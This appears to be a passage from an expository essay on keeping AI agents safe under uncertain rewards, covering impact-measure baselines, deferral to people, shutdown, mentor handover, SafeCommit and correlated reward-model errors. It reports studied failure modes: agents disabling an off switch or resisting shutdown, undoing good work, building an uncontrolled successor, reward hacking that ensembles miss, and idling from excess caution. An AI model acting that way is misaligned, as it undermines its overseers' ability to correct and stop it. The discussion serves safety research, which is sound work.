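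One baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Because eaten sushi can't be restored, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. This happened with two of the three distance measures tested. The third was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it gave the agent no reason to interfere.

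With inertia, the starting state causes a different problem. Suppose people spend a week improving the drive, which makes every option worth 7 more under both rewards. D is now worth (7, 7) and X (17, 1). Compared with Monday's state, which was worth (0, 0), X passes because the agent gets credit for other people's work, although X is 6 worse under R2 than leaving the drive alone today. If the drive had deteriorated by 2 under both rewards, Z would be worth (−1, −1) and would fail the test, even though leaving the drive alone would be worse, at (−2, −2). The agent also can't choose Monday's state.

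A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline has no reason to touch the sushi, but Krakovna and colleagues find that it can undo its own good work. In another of their simulations, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting.

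Inertia would instead let an agent use past benefits to offset later harms. If the agent's earlier work made every option worth 7 more than it would have been without the agent, X is again worth (17, 1) against (0, 0), so inertia permits deletion.

The third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing instead of taking its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues adapt it from work by Alexander Turner and others. Each comparison starts from the present, so neither past benefits nor other people's work can hide a new harm. In the experiments, agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt under every measure of distance. Unlike the other two baselines, this one also describes something the agent can do now.

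One of the measures, Turner's "attainable utility", is a little like a list of candidate rewards. It takes a set of reward functions and averages how much an act changes the best score the agent could reach under each. Because it averages, small changes under most of the rewards can mask a large loss under one, so that loss alone is not enough to rule out the act.

### When stopping is dangerous

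Comparing each act with stopping now can miss delayed effects. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether the agent acted or stopped, so comparing the two at that point shows no effect from the agent. The usual remedy is to predict the outcomes of dropping the vase and of holding on to it, and to count the difference when the agent lets go.

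A default of doing nothing from the current state onward gives the agent no reason to clean up after acts that its task required. An agent that has to open a door to go shopping has no reason to close it, because the door would also stay open if the agent did nothing. In Vika's driving example, a car that has accelerated keeps rolling at the same speed, so if the agent does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian.

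Inertia can make the driving case worse. If one candidate reward counts only how soon the car arrives, braking scores lower than rolling on under that candidate. Braking is then not an improvement under every candidate, so the rule keeps the car moving.

The post suggests changing the task reward so that the agent earns it only while the task stays done. The baseline can then start from the beginning of the task, so that an open door or a speeding car still counts as the agent's doing, and the reward offsets the incentive to undo the task. In a reply to the post, Vika explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen would usually take human input for each environment. Inertia's default has to be acceptable as well as likely, so its designers need that input.

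A vehicle at speed may have no safe form of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill any coffee in the car, an agent compared with this inaction baseline receives no penalty for spilling it.

Much larger harms can pass as well. Suppose one candidate rewards early arrival, another rewards the passengers' safety and comfort, and the agent has these options:

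| Option | Early arrival | Safety and comfort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let go of the controls | −100 | −100 |
| Race through the bends | 5 | −20 |
| Drive normally | 2 | 1 |
| Pull over | −4 | 0 |

If letting go is the default, every other option is better under both candidates, and inertia permits racing because no other option beats it under both. If pulling over is the default, racing fails on safety and comfort, and the agent drives normally. But pulling over takes a series of actions. The car has to find a place to stop, check its mirrors and keep steering for several seconds, and on a narrow bridge it may have nowhere to go. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that this kind of default is hard to define without reference to the task.

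In a comment on the 2020 post, Turner proposes training a simpler policy to show what should normally happen and using it as the baseline that the agent tries to improve on.

### Improving on a trusted policy

Companies and hospitals often have a policy in use and want to replace it only with something at least as good. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study this problem for an agent that knows its reward but is unsure how the environment responds to its acts. Write ρ(π, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π if the environment behaves according to model ξ, and π_B for the baseline policy. Their method chooses

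π_S ∈ argmax over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)].

The expression in brackets is the gain over the baseline under one model. The minimum is the smallest gain under any model that fits the data, and the method chooses the policy that maximizes this minimum. The baseline always has a gain of 0, so the chosen policy's guaranteed gain can't be negative. If no policy has a positive guaranteed gain, the agent can keep the baseline. The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the models.

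With candidate rewards in place of the models, the formula becomes the smallest-gain method for choosing among unanimous improvements:

argmax over π of min over r of [V_r(π) − V_r(π_B)],

where V_r(π) is the expected value of policy π under candidate reward r. For the archive, with D as the baseline, the smallest gains are 1 for Z, 0 for D and −6 for X and Y. Petrik and colleagues avoid the problem of units because all their models share one reward.

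Each comparison evaluates both policies under the same model. A more common test compares the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best, as in the twofold preferences of Echenique and colleagues. When uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail this test when compared with itself.

The formula also lets an agent combine policies. Petrik and colleagues point out that earlier methods either adopt the new policy everywhere or keep the old one everywhere. Their method can use the new policy in states where the model is accurate and the old one elsewhere. A file-tidying agent could clear folders of exact duplicates and follow its default for folders of drafts.

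Allowing randomised policies can make a guaranteed improvement possible where none existed. In one of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline under the first of two models and nothing under the second, while another does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an expected gain of 0.5. With candidate rewards, this reasoning leads back to the coin toss between deleting and restoring, which is worth (2, 2). A developer who distrusts that toss has to exclude randomised policies or test each possible result separately.

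Solving the original problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. It becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline policy are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest assuming exact knowledge of those effects, partly because the available data often come from running that policy. The calculation is easier still with a short list of candidate rewards and a known environment. A policy's value under each reward is then linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so the agent can use a linear program to find the policy whose smallest gain across the rewards is largest.

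A policy in current use has a track record, but only in the situations where it has been used. Suppose the agent's previous version was also trained on drives full of exact duplicates and learned to delete anything that looked redundant. Given a drive of old drafts, that version deletes them. If it is the default, the new agent deletes the drafts too, as in the second row of the first table.

### Deferring to a person

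An agent that doesn't know whether to act can ask. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this option in their assistance game, which has four steps when the person has several utilities:

1. The person makes some choices, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's utilities. The robot may also represent how uncertain its estimates are.
2. The robot picks a new act, x, to compare with the status quo, o.
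3. The robot carries out x, does nothing and leaves o in place, or defers to the person.
4. If the robot defers, the person lets x go ahead only if x beats o on every utility. Otherwise the person switches the robot off, and o stands.

In the last step, the person applies Bewley's inertia. The status quo can itself be an action. In Benavoli and colleagues' customer-service example, it might be an immediate refund, while the robot proposes that the customer send the product back for assessment first.

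The case for deferring is clearest when the person has one utility and makes no mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks x is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, while o is worth 0. Acting has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the person approves x when it is worth 10 and refuses it when it is worth −6, for an expected value of 5. Deferring yields the better of the two acts in every case, so on average it does at least as well as always acting or never acting.

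Benavoli and colleagues' Proposition 5 extends this to several utilities. One move now dominates another only if it is better across the person's utilities, and the result depends on what the robot knows and whether the person makes mistakes:

| | Robot knows the utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no mistakes | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
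| Person makes mistakes | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

The top-right entry holds for each possible person, but it can fail when the robot averages over them. Suppose o is worth (0, 0) and the robot thinks x is equally likely to be worth (10, −6) or (−6, 10). In either case the person can't rank x against o, so they refuse x and get (0, 0). Acting has an expected value of (2, 2), so it dominates deferring. The proof applies the one-utility argument to each utility in turn, which requires deferring to yield the better act on each, and it doesn't when the person keeps the status quo whenever the utilities conflict.

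This is the same problem as the coin toss between X and Y, except that the uncertainty comes from the robot's ignorance instead of a coin. A robot that chooses by expected value will act without asking, even though it knows that the person would refuse. To prevent this, designers could require x to beat o in every case the robot considers possible, or require the robot to defer when the utilities may conflict.

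The bottom-left entry also needs a qualification. If a person approves X over D half the time by mistake, deferring is worth (5, −3), which neither X nor D beats on both utilities. Benavoli and colleagues say their results concern cases where one action is strictly better than the other. In the remaining cases, they write, the robot stays undecided and takes no action, so it needs a default of its own.

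### What forced choices do to deferral

The robot's estimates come from the person's earlier choices, and forced choices can make a consistent person look erratic. In Benavoli and colleagues' model of such choices, the person blends two utilities with a varying weight. If the weight on the first utility averages t, with standard deviation τ, the probability of picking option a over option b is approximately

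Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are a's advantages over b on the two utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average advantage. The denominator acts like noise, and it grows as the utilities pull further apart. If they agree exactly, as they do for Z over D, there is no noise and the person always picks Z.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the person picks X over Z about 89 times in 100, and Y over Z just as often. They pick X over D about 99 times in 100. A robot that learns a single utility from these answers will rank deleting and restoring above indexing, and all three above leaving the drive alone. If the same person could keep the status quo when the utilities conflict, they would refuse to let the robot delete the drafts.

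The robot then has little reason to ask. Suppose it is certain that X is worth 2 more than D on its single scale. Acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth about 1.99, because the robot expects the person to refuse by mistake about 6 times in 1,000. It therefore deletes the drafts without asking.

Representing uncertainty can restore the reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a single utility from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it used only a best estimate, but sometimes did with any of three methods that track uncertainty. If each message carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes, and an uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty.

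Deferring also depends on the person knowing enough to judge x. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can fail when the person and the robot have different beliefs about the world. Someone who thinks the drafts are duplicates will approve their deletion. Asking takes time, so a default of asking needs another default for the wait. An answer can help the agent narrow its candidate rewards, but a default has to work even if nobody replies.

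### Shutting down

Shutdown is easier to specify than most defaults, and the agent can do it without waiting for an answer, but it can still cause harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses three conditions from Carey and Everitt that together guarantee people a non-negative expected benefit. The agent must shut down when told to. The person must switch it off whenever, given what they know, they expect its action to be worse than shutdown. Shutting down immediately must also have a non-negative expected value, a condition called Caution.

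Nayebi assumes Caution and also proves that a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown, can still do more harm than good. Caution would have to hold under each candidate reward, so someone would have to set the zero point of each one.

Nayebi measures an act's impact by comparing it with an imaginary act that leaves the world exactly as it is. This extends Turner's attainable utility to an agent that can observe only part of its environment. The imaginary act is harmless by definition, but the agent can't choose it. It therefore works as a reference for a penalty but not as a default for inertia, which must be an act the agent can take.

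Whether shutdown is tolerable often depends on the agent's surroundings. Benavoli and colleagues point out that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is manageable because a qualified pilot can take over. Where no one can take over, they recommend building systems that can move to a safe state. For the archive, that could mean working on a copy of the drive, so that stopping halfway leaves the original untouched.

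The agent must also leave the off switch working. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent can disable the switch to avoid being interrupted before it reaches its goal. When the penalty was measured against a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only lost options, but not if it counted any change in options. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner warns that comparing acts with the current state would give an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now, and could stay running, would count being switched off as a very large change.

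### Handing control to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that falls back on a mentor, which can be a human operator or a trusted AI policy. The agent is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises its expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers environments with rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

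At each step, the agent estimates the value of its best plan, and a mentor chooses the next action if that value is −1 or lower. Suppose L is 99 and the agent estimates a probability p of falling into a state that gives a reward of −99 for ever. Even if everything else gives the maximum reward of 1, the value of its best plan is 1 − 100p, so the mentor takes over if the chance of disaster is 2 per cent or more.

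Unprecedented events raise this chance. If an event has never happened, the agent's experience can't rule out an environment in which the event's first occurrence sets every later reward to −L. The shorter the description of the event, the simpler this environment is and the more weight it gets.

The safety guarantee concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program and C is a constant, then whenever

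L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own optimising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. "The agent deletes a file that has no identical copy" is a fairly simple event, so with a large enough L a mentor would have to be the first to delete a draft. The protection weakens with repetition. Once mentors have caused the event often enough, the agent may cause it too.

The agent also lets a mentor take over for a while at random moments, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting such a period falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. The expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is bounded, but the bound grows in proportion to L. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles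 the L required, and so doubles the bound.

These guarantees assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers and that that environment's real rewards never fall below 0. They also assume that the mentors never cause the harmful event themselves, which is a strong requirement because a mentor has to act safely in whatever situation the agent has already created. The agent as defined is not computable, so any working version would be an approximation. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and may never achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have.

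This rule compares the agent's best plan with a fixed threshold, not with what the mentor would achieve. The agent has one reward signal and a complete ranking of its plans, so the rule doesn't detect disagreement between candidate rewards. If the signal is wrong in a familiar way, the agent can keep maximising it without calling the mentor.

Normally, the agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over, so it has less reason to interfere with a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might still build a successor without this rule, and that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

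## Which candidates hold a veto, and how questions and tests narrow them

Under inertia, each candidate reward can block any departure from the default, so the agent's behaviour depends on which rewards are on its list. Suppose a third reward, R3 ("fewer files, with the remaining ones left exactly as they were"), also fits the archive training. Indexing writes a tag into each draft, so the compromise (Z) is worth −0.01 under R3, and R3 blocks it. R2 already blocks deletion (X) and R1 already blocks restoring every version (Y), so the agent now leaves the drive alone (D). It would do the same even if R3 were considered very implausible, because unanimity ignores both how plausible a candidate is and how large the loss would be under it.

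Adding a candidate can only remove unanimous preferences, so a long list tends to make the agent idle. For almost any useful act, one can invent a reward that ranks it just below doing nothing. A short list is more dangerous. If the developers never think of R2 and list only R1, deletion counts as a clear improvement and the agent deletes the drafts. The true reward must be on the list, and the agent's probabilities must be right, for inertia to keep the agent from acts that the true reward ranks below the default.

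Under the permissive rules, a far-fetched candidate can instead make a harmful action permissible. If it ranks wiping the drive highest, E-admissibility and maximality both permit wiping the drive.

### Drawing the line by plausibility

One way to limit which candidates hold a veto is to give each a probability and drop those below a cut-off. All the candidates fit the training data equally well, so the probabilities have to come from something else, such as a preference for simpler rewards.

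Which candidates pass a cut-off also depends on how finely the developers divide them. Suppose R1 has a probability of 60 per cent, R2 has 40 per cent, and the cut-off is 5 per cent. The developers then replace R2 with ten versions that differ only in how they treat misspelt file names, each with a probability of 4 per cent. All ten fall below the cut-off, leaving only R1, and the agent deletes the drafts. A safer method is to add candidates, starting with the most probable, until the list covers, say, 95 per cent. That keeps R1 and nine of the ten versions.

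Either method has a sharp cutoff, so a tiny change in R3's probability can move it on or off the list and thereby determine whether the agent may index anything at all.

### Widening the list as the stakes rise

A fixed cut-off treats trivial and serious decisions alike. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) instead proposes a set of probabilities that widens as the stakes rise.

Hill's example is an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Of 15 balls drawn with replacement, nine were black. A bet that pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white is worth taking if more than 40 per cent of the balls are black. The draws are just strong enough to reject a 40 per cent share at the 10 per cent significance level, so taking the bet seems reasonable. A bet that pays $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white has the same break-even point, but many people would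 want better evidence before taking it. Bewley's theory can't allow this difference for someone who values money linearly, because its independence axiom requires the same preference about both bets.

In Hill's model, the chooser has a nested family of sets of probabilities. A larger set represents a higher level of confidence, since fewer claims hold throughout it. Each pair of options f and g is assigned a set C(f, g) according to the stakes, and

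f is at least as good as g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C(f, g).

With the same utilities, a chooser who uses larger sets ranks fewer pairs. Hill suggests reading the sets as levels of a hierarchy. Cabinet ministers might settle small matters among themselves, while larger matters need agreement from the whole government or from every elected representative. In the archive, acts that the agent can undo could need approval only from R1 and R2, while permanent acts would also need it from R3 and other unlikely candidates. R3 would then lose its veto over a removable index but keep it over anything irreversible.

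Someone has to define the stakes, and Hill allows several definitions, including the worst outcome that either option could produce and the largest difference between the options in any state. The choice matters when small acts add up. A person could accept the $15 bet one copy at a time, up to 100,000 copies, which together make the million-dollar bet. The stakes are low at every step if they are measured by the difference between the options, but if they are measured by the worst outcome, they rise with every copy until the wider set applies. An agent that deletes drafts one at a time needs a definition under which the stakes rise as the deletions add up, as they do with the worst outcome.

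Hill varies only the beliefs and measures the stakes with a single utility function. Candidate rewards don't provide such a measure, because multiplying one of them by 100 would make its stakes look 100 times larger. Developers could instead measure the stakes by something outside the rewards, such as the number of files that no backup can restore.

### SafeCommit: acting only when every retained world is safe

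*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a working unanimity rule for agents built on language models. These agents keep notes from earlier tasks, and a note can be out of date, contradict other evidence or come from an attacker. The rule operates between the agent's reasoning and its tools. Its candidates are "worlds", which are possible states of the facts that matter for safety.

In their example, an agent has to remove temporary files and email a completion notice. Its notes list a folder as disposable and an address as approved. Three worlds fit the evidence:

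| World | Deleting the folder | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| Both notes are still correct | Safe | Safe |
| The folder now holds shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| Someone planted or replaced the address | Safe | Unsafe |

An act gets a certificate only if it is safe in every world the agent retains. Here neither act gets one, although both are safe in the world the notes describe.

SafeCommit decides which worlds to retain using split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases. It scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence, using signs such as the age of a note or a conflict with a tool's output. Developers collect past cases in which they know the true world, then find a threshold that would have retained the true world in a share 1 − α of those cases. With 2,000 past cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 1,901st-smallest score given to a true world.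 If new cases resemble the old ones, the retained set includes the true world at least 95 per cent of the time.

The bound on unsafe acts follows directly. A certified act is safe in every retained world, so it can be unsafe only if the true world is missing, which has a probability of at most α. This assumes that someone proposed the true world in the first place. If β is the probability that nobody did, then

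P(unsafe commit) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β,

where a commit is an act that the agent carries out. Better calibration can lower α but does nothing about β.

When no act has a certificate, the agent looks for a probe, a check with few side effects, such as reading a file's metadata or doing a dry run. It estimates how much each probe would shrink, on average, the set of worlds that block some act, and divides this by the resources the probe uses. In the example, checking who owns the folder could unblock the deletion, and a directory lookup could unblock the email. If no probe is worth the resources it uses, or the budget runs out, the agent waits, asks for approval or gives up.

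Akewar and Ranjan test this in a controlled simulator. Each episode has three possible acts and three to six worlds, some of which are supported by misleading evidence. The probes always return correct answers, and the list of worlds always includes the true one. The table shows averages over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, with α = 0.05.

| Method | Unsafe commits | Task success | Fallback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
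| Act on the single likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one random world, then act on the likeliest | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Unanimity without probes is safe mainly because the agent does nothing in more than half the episodes. The bound includes those episodes, but of the acts the agent carried out, about 5.3 per cent were unsafe, slightly more than α. A single well-chosen probe raises task success to 95.1 per cent without noticeably increasing unsafe commits.

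Akewar and Ranjan also removed the true world from the list in about 10 per cent of episodes. Unsafe commits rose to 10.1 per cent, while fallbacks stayed at zero. The remaining worlds could all support a wrong act, and the probes could only distinguish among worlds on the list, so the agent had no sign that the true one was missing.

### What changes when the candidates are rewards

SafeCommit needs a separate judgement, for each world, of whether an act is safe. To apply it to candidate rewards, a designer could count an act as safe under a candidate when it scores higher than the default. The certificate is then the same as inertia's test, which only Z passes in the archive. The bound would limit how often the agent takes an act that is no better than the default under the true reward.

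Calibration is harder for rewards than for worlds. Developers can go back and check whether a folder was shared, but to calibrate rewards they need past cases that resemble the new one and in which someone established which reward was right. The training archives can't supply such cases, because R1 and R2 agree there.

The agent also needs different probes, because no file's metadata can show whether the developers meant R1 or R2. It has to ask a person or watch what people choose, which helps only if the developers meant one of the two.

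SafeCommit's way of choosing probes still applies here. Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely and Z is unavailable, so R2 blocks deletion and R1 blocks restoring. A question that settles which reward the developers meant has a 50 per cent chance of unblocking deletion and a 50 per cent chance of unblocking restoring. Asking which of ten versions of R2 they had in mind could yield more information in the ordinary sense, but if all ten reject deletion and approve restoring, the answer would not change what the agent may do.

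SafeCommit also merges worlds that mark the same acts as safe, which never changes the certificates. Developers could likewise merge rewards that approve the same acts. This would make long lists easier to handle, but each merge would apply only to the current menu, since two rewards that agree about this drive may disagree about the next one.

The largest difference is probably in β. A programmer can list the ways a file path might be out of date, but there is no comparable list of what people might care about.

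### Learners that ask when their hypotheses disagree

An older line of learning algorithms, sometimes called "knows what it knows" learning, uses the same idea. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses and keeps those that fit every answer so far. If they all make the same prediction, it gives that prediction. Otherwise it asks for the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 1,000 asks at most 999 questions, or about ten if each question halves the list.

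Such a learner makes no mistakes if the truth is on the list and the answers are correct. When the truth is missing, the remaining hypotheses can all imply the same false conclusion. If the answers eventually eliminate every hypothesis, the learner can at least detect the problem.

In more recent work, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the finite list and ask how often an agent needs help if some mistakes are permanent. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. In each round it has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Because the probabilities multiply, an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through all of them.

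Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn when mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm's shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent acts by itself when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

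An agent of this kind doesn't need a list of rewards, but it needs a good measure of distance. If it compares drives by size and number of similar files, a drive of old drafts may look just like a drive of duplicates, and the agent won't ask about it. A disagreement between two candidate rewards about the drafts would reveal the difference. The distance test could prompt a question about an unfamiliar drive even if every listed reward is wrong about it in the same way. Since the two tests fail in different circumstances, there is a reason to use both.

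### Ensembles that share their errors

Developers often train an ensemble of reward models, which score an AI system's responses, and they could treat each model as a candidate. The protection then depends on whether the models disagree where they are wrong.

Candidate reward models can disagree even when they are trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models this way, all using the same underlying language model but each with its own small scoring layer. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. But variance in raw scores can overstate disagreement about preferences, because it also includes differences in the models' zero points.

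Shared errors are a bigger worry, and most of the recent evidence comes from language models that answer questions or judge responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. On another, the average was 60 per cent. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often.

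Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of judges that each pick the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92 per cent of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Using different companies' models hardly helped. Leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Google models.

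*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides somewhat more encouraging evidence for using different models. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated answers from the same model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher than panels of the same size made by resampling one model.

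Unlike the majority votes used in most of this work, a unanimity rule lets a single correct candidate block a harmful act. Suppose three candidates each wrongly approve 8 per cent of harmful acts. All three will approve about one harmful act in 2,000 if their errors are independent, but the full 8 per cent if their errors coincide completely, in which case the second and third candidates add no protection.

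A weaker model that makes different mistakes may therefore be more useful than another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. If five such models each had an independent 66 per cent chance of approving a good act, all five would approve it only about one time in eight. Smaller models might help more if their disapproval triggered a question than if it vetoed the act.

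Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's own scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. They write each model's score as the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. If any function of the response that averages zero is added to the true quality and subtracted from every model's error, the shared error changes but the scores, and therefore the disagreement among the models, stay the same. Finding the shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer. The same limit applies to SafeCommit's β, because comparing the listed candidates can't show whether the right one is missing.

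Searching through many responses makes shared errors worse, because the search favours responses that the whole ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss in quality, relative to the best of K responses, by

2√(2v log K),

where v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. Going from 2 responses to 32 multiplies this bound by about 2.2. An agent that searches a long menu for unanimous improvements faces the same problem, since it has more chances to find an act that every candidate overrates.

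In tests with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Ensembles still helped on school mathematics problems, where using five models instead of one raised the rate of selecting correct responses by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overrating of selected responses. Scoring each response by its lowest rating, the method tested that is closest to a veto, did not clearly beat a simple average. However, the generator solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test could reveal little difference between the methods.

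### When evidence widens disagreement

An answer that rules out R1 or R2 never leaves the agent with fewer unanimous preferences, but learning a fact can. When an agent's beliefs are sets of probabilities, some observations make a belief less precise whatever their outcome, an effect called dilation.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example in which learning something makes a probability less precise. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects the urn from which a marble is drawn, so the probability of black is exactly one half. But someone who learns which urn was selected, whichever it is, knows nothing about its contents, so for them the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

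Suppose a bet pays 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Before the chooser learns which urn it is, the bet is worth 1. Afterwards it is worth anything from −1 to 3, so a worst-case chooser would refuse it. A worst-case chooser who foresees this will pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives a similar case. An agent knows the probability of an event and has to guess whether it will happen after observing a signal whose connection to the event is completely unknown. If the agent updates every distribution in its set, it loses all the information it had, and under the worst-case rule it guesses at random. If the event's probability was 90 per cent, ignoring the signal would make the agent right nine times in ten instead of half the time. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that one method of updating can produce dilation where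 another does not.

The archive's coin toss between deletion and restoring has the same structure, with rewards in place of probabilities. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin, with heads meaning deletion, and the agent may look at it before deciding whether to follow it or leave the drive alone. Following it without looking is worth (2, 2), which is better than the default's (0, 0) under both candidates. If the agent looks, however, one candidate vetoes whichever act the coin selected, so an inertial agent keeps the default and gets (0, 0). The agent would therefore give up almost 2 under each candidate to avoid seeing the coin.

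With a single probability distribution and a single utility function, this can't happen. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the agent can choose the best act for each possible finding, or ignore it.

Maximality lies between these cases. An agent that looks at the coin may then follow it or not, since neither choice is unanimously better. Under R1, looking is worth 5 if the agent follows only heads and −3 if it follows only tails. Not looking is worth 2, in between, and the same holds under R2. Maximality therefore permits the agent to look, to decline, or even to pay a small amount to avoid looking. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. Their proof builds on Good's result that, under each distribution, the best choices the agent might make after learning are worth at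 least as much as not learning.

An agent that can commit to a policy in advance avoids the loss. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* compares whole policies chosen before the information arrives. Ignoring the information is one of these policies, so access to the information can't lower the value of the best policy. Danan and colleagues' restriction, which discounts agreement when tastes conflict over the outcomes, also removes the problem in the archive, because the agent then refuses the blind toss and has nothing to lose by looking.

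Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the agent's decision rule. Suppose R1 and R2 share a common scale and the agent can ask which one the developers meant. The answer would let it choose an act worth 10 under that reward. Without the answer, a worst-case chooser would take Z, which guarantees 1, so it values the answer at 9. An agent that maximised expected value would value the answer at no more than 8, whatever probability it gave R1, because some act is always worth at least 2 on average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves that this gap can arise in general and attributes it to the lack of randomised acts. If the worst-case chooser may also toss the coin between X and Y, its guaranteed value without asking rises to 2, and the answer is worth 8.

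## Sequences of choices: exploitation, missed gains and proposed repairs

Permissive rules can let an agent make a series of individually acceptable choices and end up worse off under every candidate reward than when it started. Inertia can cause an agent to pass up a gain that would have left it better off under every candidate reward.

Suppose the archive agent won't act on the drive until the end of the week. Until then it keeps one plan, which it can exchange when someone offers another. On Monday the plan is deletion (X), worth (10, −6). The other plans are restoring every version (Y), worth (−6, 10); deletion with a better tool (X+), worth (11, −5); and deletion with a worse tool (X−), worth (9, −7).

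### Two ways to lose

A permissive agent may exchange X for Y, because the two are incomparable. If someone then offers X− for Y, the agent may accept, because R1 ranks X− above Y. The agent ends up with X−, which both candidate rewards rank below X. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit each exchange, since the two rules agree whenever there are only two options.

Inertia prevents this loss. If the agent treats its current plan as the default, it refuses to give up X for Y because Y is worse than X under R1. But suppose the agent can get X+ only by first holding Y. X+ is better than X under both candidate rewards, yet the inertial agent never gets it, because it won't trade X for Y. Even if it held Y, it would refuse to trade Y for X+, since R2 assigns 10 to Y and −5 to X+.

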